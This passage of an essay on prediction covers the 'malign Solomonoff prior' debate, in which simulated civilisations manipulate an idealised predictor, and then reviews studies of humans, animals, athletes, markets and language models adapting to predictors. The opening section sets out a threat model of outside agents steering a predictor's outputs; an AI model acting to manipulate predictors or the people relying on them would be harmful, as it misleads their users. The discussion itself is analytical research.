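Wei Dai replied with a comparison of program lengths. Suppose that both universes have the same laws of physics, and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each of which its rulers can alter at crucial moments. The real observer's data and the simulated data then have descriptions of the following lengths:

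$$\begin{aligned}
\text{real:}\quad & K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{start of Predictoria} \mid \text{laws}) + K(\text{place of the observer}) \\
\text{simulated:}\quad & K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{start of Adversaria} \mid \text{laws}) + K(\text{place of the simulation})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $K(\text{start} \mid \text{laws})$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the starting conditions given the laws. Dai argues that the two totals are about equal, because Adversaria's computers and plans develop from its starting conditions and add nothing to the description. He concludes that the simulations together outweigh the real Predictoria. Adversaria can also stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from Predictoria's latest history, so the weight of the simulations need not fall as Predictoria sees more normal days.

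A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that running a trillion simulations doesn't give Adversaria a trillion times the weight of a civilisation that runs only one. Picking out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain from having a trillion of them.

Wyeth adds that the description must specify when Adversaria interferes. Fewer than 1,024 moments have descriptions shorter than 10 bits, however long Predictoria lasts, so simply described moments become rare over time. Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere, but the fear of interference might affect its decisions for many years before then.

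Dai's reply and later conversations partly changed Wyeth's mind. He now thinks the mixture has a real gap, because its hypotheses don't start from the fact that a computer inside the world is making the predictions. An honest hypothesis must use bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet instead of from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. The Adversaria hypothesis can leave out much of this information, because Adversaria's inhabitants care only about places where somebody makes decisions. Wyeth is unsure whether this saves more bits than describing Adversaria's physics requires.

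Wyeth still thinks the argument requires a lot of Adversaria, which must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, care about influencing other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals that have other aims. Predictoria must also be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the mixture "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

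## Whether real players and markets change when they are predicted

Real agents may be much easier to predict than the agents in the theorems. An evader contradicts every forecast, and Foster and Young's players never choose a move even slightly worse than the best. People, animals and investors may not notice that somebody is predicting them, or may notice and be unable to change. A predictor using a short rule could then keep beating them for as long as the game lasts.

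### Machines that beat people at matching pennies

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a relay machine that played matching pennies against people. Bell Labs' summary of the project, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (2009), presents it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which would help a telephone company whose customers' needs keep changing.

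*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes SEER's exact rules. SEER sorts rounds into eight situations, according to whether it won the round before last, whether it then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it won the last round. For each situation, it keeps a count of whether repeating or switching would have won more often. The count stops at 3 in either direction, so old rounds soon stop mattering. If SEER won the last two times it was in the current situation, it follows the count. If it won only one of them, it follows the count with probability 3/4, and if it lost both, it chooses at random.

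SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3%, by Hagelbarger's count. A fair coin would do that well less than once in a billion such series, so the edge is real but small, about 6.5 pennies per hundred rounds.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It uses the same eight situations, seen from the opponent's side, and stores only what the opponent did the last two times each one occurred. If the opponent made the same move both times, the machine predicts that move again. Otherwise it plays at random. The two machines played each other several thousand times, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software, Shannon's machine won all ten matches of 200 rounds, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. SEER was ahead after 50 rounds in three of those matches.

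Breazu and colleagues also wrote a program that searches the record for the longest earlier stretch of play that matches the latest rounds, then predicts that play will continue the same way. It beat Shannon's machine by an average score of 113.7 to 86.3 and never used a match longer than five rounds.

A person who knows Shannon's rule can beat his machine. Suppose the player switched the last two times in the current situation. The machine predicts another switch, so the player repeats and wins. The next time this situation comes up, the two remembered actions differ, so the machine guesses at random and the player wins half the time. If the player repeats again in that round, the machine will predict a repeat the time after, and the player can switch and win. Certain wins therefore alternate with even chances, and the player wins 75% of rounds on average. The player has to remember the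 last two actions in each of eight situations, which is trivial for a computer but hard for a person in the middle of a game.

Shannon's machine thus has an advantage only over people who don't know its rule or can't keep track of it. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a newer program for the same game that keeps updating its model of the human player by Bayes' rule. The program draws on cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other.

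### People who know that a computer is predicting them

Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity*, tested whether it helps players to be warned that they will be predicted. Students played 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that looked for patterns in their past moves and results. One group knew only that they should try to win. The other also knew that the program would try to predict them and that they needed to be as random as possible. Each player started with 100 points, gained one for a win and lost one for a defeat.

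| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 51 | 48 |
| Average final score | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| Players who beat the computer | 3 | 4 |

A player who chose at random would finish with 100 points on average, so both groups were clearly predictable. The warning made no clear difference, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by about 3 to 1. However, the two groups may have had similar beliefs about whether they were being predicted. When asked afterwards to rate from 1 to 7 how much the computer seemed to be predicting them, the players without a warning averaged 4.4 and those with one averaged 4.7. The students also earned nothing extra for winning.

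By another measure, the same players looked random. Wong and colleagues compressed each player's moves with a Lempel–Ziv program, which replaces repeated stretches with shorter codes, and divided the result by the average for sequences from a random number generator. During the game, each group's average score was between 0.973 and 1.027, the range that contains 95% of the generator's sequences. The researchers conclude that people in competition can be as random as a standard generator.

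That conclusion is too strong, since only 7 of the 99 players beat the computer. An average over about 50 people varies much less than a single sequence, so if everyone in a group had chosen at random, the group's average would almost certainly have been between 0.995 and 1.005. That makes the wider range a lenient test. The predictor also had a record of who won each round, which the compression program lacked. A player who usually changes move after losing can produce moves that look irregular on their own but are predictable from the results. An observer who looks for short descriptions therefore needs a record of both players' moves.

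People adapt more to some predictors than to others. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul had people play against computer opponents that each exploited one kind of pattern in a person's play. People changed simple patterns in how one move followed another, but had much more trouble changing complicated ones. They showed similar limits when they had to discover a fixed pattern in the computer's play. According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, players in such experiments typically gained no visible advantage until they had played tens of rounds.

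Habits also persist when nobody exploits them. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, had people play a computer that chose at random. The players were more likely to change their move after a defeat or a draw. They tended to switch from rock to scissors after a defeat, and from rock to paper after a draw. Every move wins equally often against this opponent, so the habit didn't reduce their wins and they had no reason to drop it.

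Players may react differently to losing when their opponent is stronger. In the competitive game in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, people chose more randomly after losing. Those who did this most were the least successful, because they stopped using what they had learned about their opponent. But the same paper points out that random choice is a safe fallback against an opponent who is good at prediction. SEER similarly falls back on random choice after two defeats in the same situation.

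### Monkeys and rats against stronger predictors

Experiments on animals can last long enough to show how a player changes when the predictor improves. In a study that Dominic Barraclough, Michelle Conroy and Daeyeol Lee published in 2004, three rhesus monkeys each played matching pennies tens of thousands of times for rewards. Harré (2018), in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, re-analyses their data and describes the three computer opponents:

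- Algorithm 0 chose at random.
- Algorithm 1 checked whether the monkey favoured one side, either overall or after a particular sequence of up to four of its own choices, and exploited any statistically significant bias.
- Algorithm 2 made the same checks and also looked for biases that followed particular sequences of choices and rewards.

Harré measures how much information the previous round gives about a monkey's next choice. The maximum is 1 bit, which would make the choice completely predictable. Over 155,758 rounds against algorithm 1, the measure rose for all three monkeys and ended close to 1 bit for one. Most of the information came from whether the monkey had just received a reward. A monkey that always went left after a reward and right after a miss would reach exactly 1 bit.

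Algorithm 1 can't detect such a habit because it ignores rewards. If it finds no bias in the monkey's choices, it plays at random, so the rewards arrive at random and choices that follow them look random too. Anyone who records the rewards could predict the monkey perfectly, but the monkey loses nothing to algorithm 1.

Algorithm 2 also records the monkeys' rewards. Over 112,671 rounds against it, all three monkeys came to rely less on the last reward, but that reward remained the best single clue to their choices for the first few thousand rounds. They adapted to the better predictor slowly enough for an observer to exploit this pattern in the meantime.

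In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats choose between a left and a right port. A rat could earn a reward only at the port that the computer had not predicted. The weakest predictor, competitor 1, was about as strong as the last one used in the monkey experiments. It is the same as algorithm 2, according to *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*. Competitor 1 exploited a bias only once it passed a set threshold, while competitor 2 reacted to any bias. Competitor 3 used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak clues into one strong prediction.

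In the first comparison, twelve rats faced competitor 1, thirteen faced competitor 2 and another twelve faced competitor 3. Tervo and colleagues also replayed the rats' recorded choices against stronger predictors. The table shows how often the rats earned a reward in their first session, and how often the same choices would have earned one in the replays. Random choices would earn a reward half the time.

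| Choices made against | Competitor 1 | Competitor 2 | Competitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor 1 | 41.6% | 34.4% (replay) | 30.6% (replay) |
| Competitor 2 | not replayed | 43.0% | 35.4% (replay) |

All these figures are below 50%, so the predictors were winning. But rats that actually faced competitor 2 earned more from it than the replayed rats did, which shows that they had become less predictable. Rats that faced competitor 3 earned about as much in their first session as the others did against weaker opponents.

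In later sessions, some rats beat competitor 1 in up to 60% of rounds. Random choice can't achieve this, so they must have learned to anticipate its predictions. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023) estimate the complexity of the rats' choices in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*. They find that it fell as the rats settled on simple patterns such as left-right-right, which misled the weaker predictors. A short description would have predicted the rats well, but competitor 1 used the wrong ones.

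Rats that faced competitor 3 seemed to stop using feedback altogether. Tervo and colleagues moved 16 of these rats, and 8 that had faced competitor 2, to a new task without any signal that the game had changed. One sequence of three choices, for example left-left-right, now always earned a reward. Repeating it would earn a reward in 33% of rounds, while random choices would earn one in about 16%. By the third session, the competitor 2 rats were earning rewards in 23.8% of rounds, about the same rate as rats with more than 15 sessions of practice. The competitor 3 rats were still earning them in only 14.5%, although in the first session they had hit on the rewarded sequence by chance about as often as the competitor 2 rats.

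The researchers could switch this mode on and off by changing the signals that one brain region, the locus coeruleus, sends to another, the anterior cingulate cortex. This makes it unlikely that the rats were using a strategy too complicated to recognise.

Zenil and colleagues doubt that the choices were truly random. They think a rat imitates randomness by tracking its recent moves to avoid repeating them too often. The two accounts are compatible, since an animal can ignore its rewards and still remember where it last went. If Zenil and colleagues are right, a stronger predictor than competitor 3 might still find a pattern.

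### Professional athletes

Professional athletes have much more practice than laboratory volunteers, and more to gain. Serving in tennis resembles matching pennies, because the server chooses a side of the service box and the receiver tries to anticipate it. In equilibrium, serves to the two sides must win points equally often, or the server would use the better side more. Each choice must also be independent of earlier ones, as in matching pennies.

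Mark Walker and John Wooders tested both conditions in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), using ten important matches. They compared the success of serves to the left and to the right in 40 cases, one for each server on each side of the court. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in one case, and chance alone would produce about two. But the servers switched between left and right too often for their choices to be independent.

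Footballers did even better in early studies of penalty kicks. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose examined 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues and found them consistent with equilibrium. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), used 1,417 kicks and found that scoring rates were equal across directions and that players' choices did not depend on earlier kicks.

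These tests are weaker than they look because each player takes few penalties. Suppose a kicker takes 15 penalties to each side, with an 80% chance of scoring on one side and a 60% chance on the other. A standard test would miss this serious weakness in the kicker's play about three times in four.

In larger samples, professionals' choices look further from optimal. Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 play calls in American football in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009). Pitchers threw too many fastballs, and football teams passed too little. Both also switched too often from one type of pitch or play to another. Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting these errors would win a football team more than half an extra game each season.

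Researchers have since disagreed about how close tennis players come to equilibrium. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders analysed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. They found that success rates were very close to equilibrium for men and somewhat less close for women, and that better players were closer to it. But *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), by Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong, analyses whole service games instead of single points, and finds that most of the elite servers it studies could win significantly more games by changing where they serve.

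Small departures from independence give an opponent little information. If a server switches sides 55% of the time instead of 50%, a forecaster who knows this saves only about 0.007 bits per serve. A rule that takes 5 bits to state would therefore shorten the total description only after about 700 serves, far more than one opponent sees in a match. An observer with a database can detect the habit much sooner than the receiver and use it for as long as the server doesn't find out.

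### Stock returns after publication

Financial markets offer a test because the date when a predictor became public is known. Finance journals have published many characteristics that predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to company earnings. Once a predictor is public, investors can buy the shares it identifies, which raises their prices and reduces later returns. Investors do this to make a profit, and the market as a whole behaves as an adaptive source even if none of them wants the forecast to fail.

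David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 published predictors of stock returns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). Compared with returns in the original researchers' data, returns were on average 26% lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that originally earned 1% a month would on average have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%.

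Much of the first drop may be statistical bias. Researchers try many characteristics and publish the ones with the highest returns. Some of those returns were high by luck, which doesn't continue in new data. The drop came before publication, so it can't be a reaction to it, but some investors may have read early drafts. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on the bias and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the research.

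Researchers disagree about how much bias there is. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated in 2020 that bias accounts for only about 12% of the original returns, which would leave more of the decline to be explained by investors' reactions. But in *Replicating Anomalies*, published the same year, Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang gave less weight to very small companies and found that 65% of 452 predictors failed a conventional test of significance. If a pattern was never real, its disappearance doesn't show that anyone reacted to it.

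Evidence from other countries helps separate the two explanations. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Most of the original research used American data, so a lucky pattern there should have been weak abroad from the start. Returns persisted elsewhere, which suggests that many patterns are real and that investors haven't removed them. Trading costs may be one reason, since McLean and Pontiff found that higher returns remained in shares that are risky or expensive to trade.

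### Language models in repeated games

Researchers can run thousands of rounds between language models cheaply and control what information each model gets about its opponent. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Elif Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in ten-round games. In one game, two players do best by coordinating, but each prefers a different outcome, so a fair solution is to alternate between the two outcomes. GPT-4 did poorly against a partner that alternated. It could predict this pattern when asked, but it adapted its own play only when the researchers had it state a prediction before choosing.

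Alicia Vidler and Toby Walsh tested GPT-4o mini on rock-paper-scissors in *Playing games with Large language models* (2025). Its moves were often strongly biased even when they told it to choose randomly. A simple count of past moves would predict such a player better than chance. A language model that can run code can avoid this bias by drawing its moves from a random number generator.

Both studies used models that newer ones have overtaken, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Akata and colleagues' result is more useful as a warning about method, because it shows that a model can predict an opponent without acting on the prediction. Researchers who measured only prediction or only action would misjudge how the model responds to being predicted.

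### Why some habits last

A player notices a predictor mainly by losing to it, and small losses look like bad luck. SEER's opponents lost 53.3% of rounds. At that rate, a player would need about 1,800 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the disadvantage with an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. At the 58.4% loss rate of rats in their first sessions against competitor 1, about 280 rounds would be enough. Halving the loss rate's excess over 50% quadruples the number of rounds needed.

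This fits most of the evidence. The monkeys' dependence on rewards hurt their results once algorithm 2 began to exploit it, and it faded. The habits that Dyson and colleagues observed did no harm and persisted. Excessive switching hurts athletes' results a little, but perhaps too little for them to notice. In markets, investors can calculate the gain from exploiting a regularity directly from published data, so even modest regularities shrink if they are cheap to exploit.

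Losing doesn't make players less predictable if they don't know what to change. The students who played 200 rounds against Wong and colleagues' program finished more than 20 points down on average, and most of them didn't find a way to beat it. People who try to be random usually repeat the same move too rarely, and the students reduced this bias during the game by making longer runs of repeated moves. Their runs stayed longer after the game, when they had no opponent, but by the compression measure their sequences were no longer clearly more random than before the game. They seem to have unlearned one habit while other patterns came back.

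An observer can therefore preserve a regularity by exploiting it only occasionally, or by forecasting without taking anything from the agent. An observer who has to win every round gives the agent more evidence that it is being predicted and a stronger reason to change.

### Separating knowledge from defeat

None of these studies establishes whether players change because they know about the predictor or because they lose to it. Wong and colleagues varied the warning but kept the same predictor, while Tervo and colleagues varied the predictor for rats, which couldn't be told about it. The brain-imaging study *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* came closer to separating the two causes. Thirty students played a version of matching pennies against a person, a program with a fixed random strategy and a program that learned to predict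 them, and they knew which opponent they were facing. But the instructions and the opponent changed together, so either could explain a difference in play.

A decisive experiment would separately vary the opponent and what players are told about it. It could use four opponents: one that plays at random, one that exploits patterns in the player's moves, one that exploits patterns in both the moves and the results, and a strong learning program. Some players facing each opponent would be told nothing, some would be told that the computer was predicting them, and some would be told its exact rule. Players who faced the random opponent but believed it was predicting them would show the effect of the belief alone.

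Learning the rule matters because it lets players exploit the predictor as well as evade it. Against Shannon's machine, a player who randomises wins 50% of rounds, while one who uses the rule perfectly wins 75%. A win rate well above 50% would show that people can use their knowledge of a predictor to beat it, and a rate near 50% would suggest that they only become harder to predict. The researchers could also replay every sequence against the other predictors, as Tervo and colleagues did with the rats, to see whether a player had become less predictable in general or had only dropped the pattern that one opponent was exploiting.

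The experiment would need about 4,350 rounds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 53%. At 200 rounds per player, that is 22 players in each of the twelve groups, or 264 in all. Differences between players would raise that number. The players should earn money for winning, and some should play for thousands of rounds, since the monkeys took that long to stop following their rewards.
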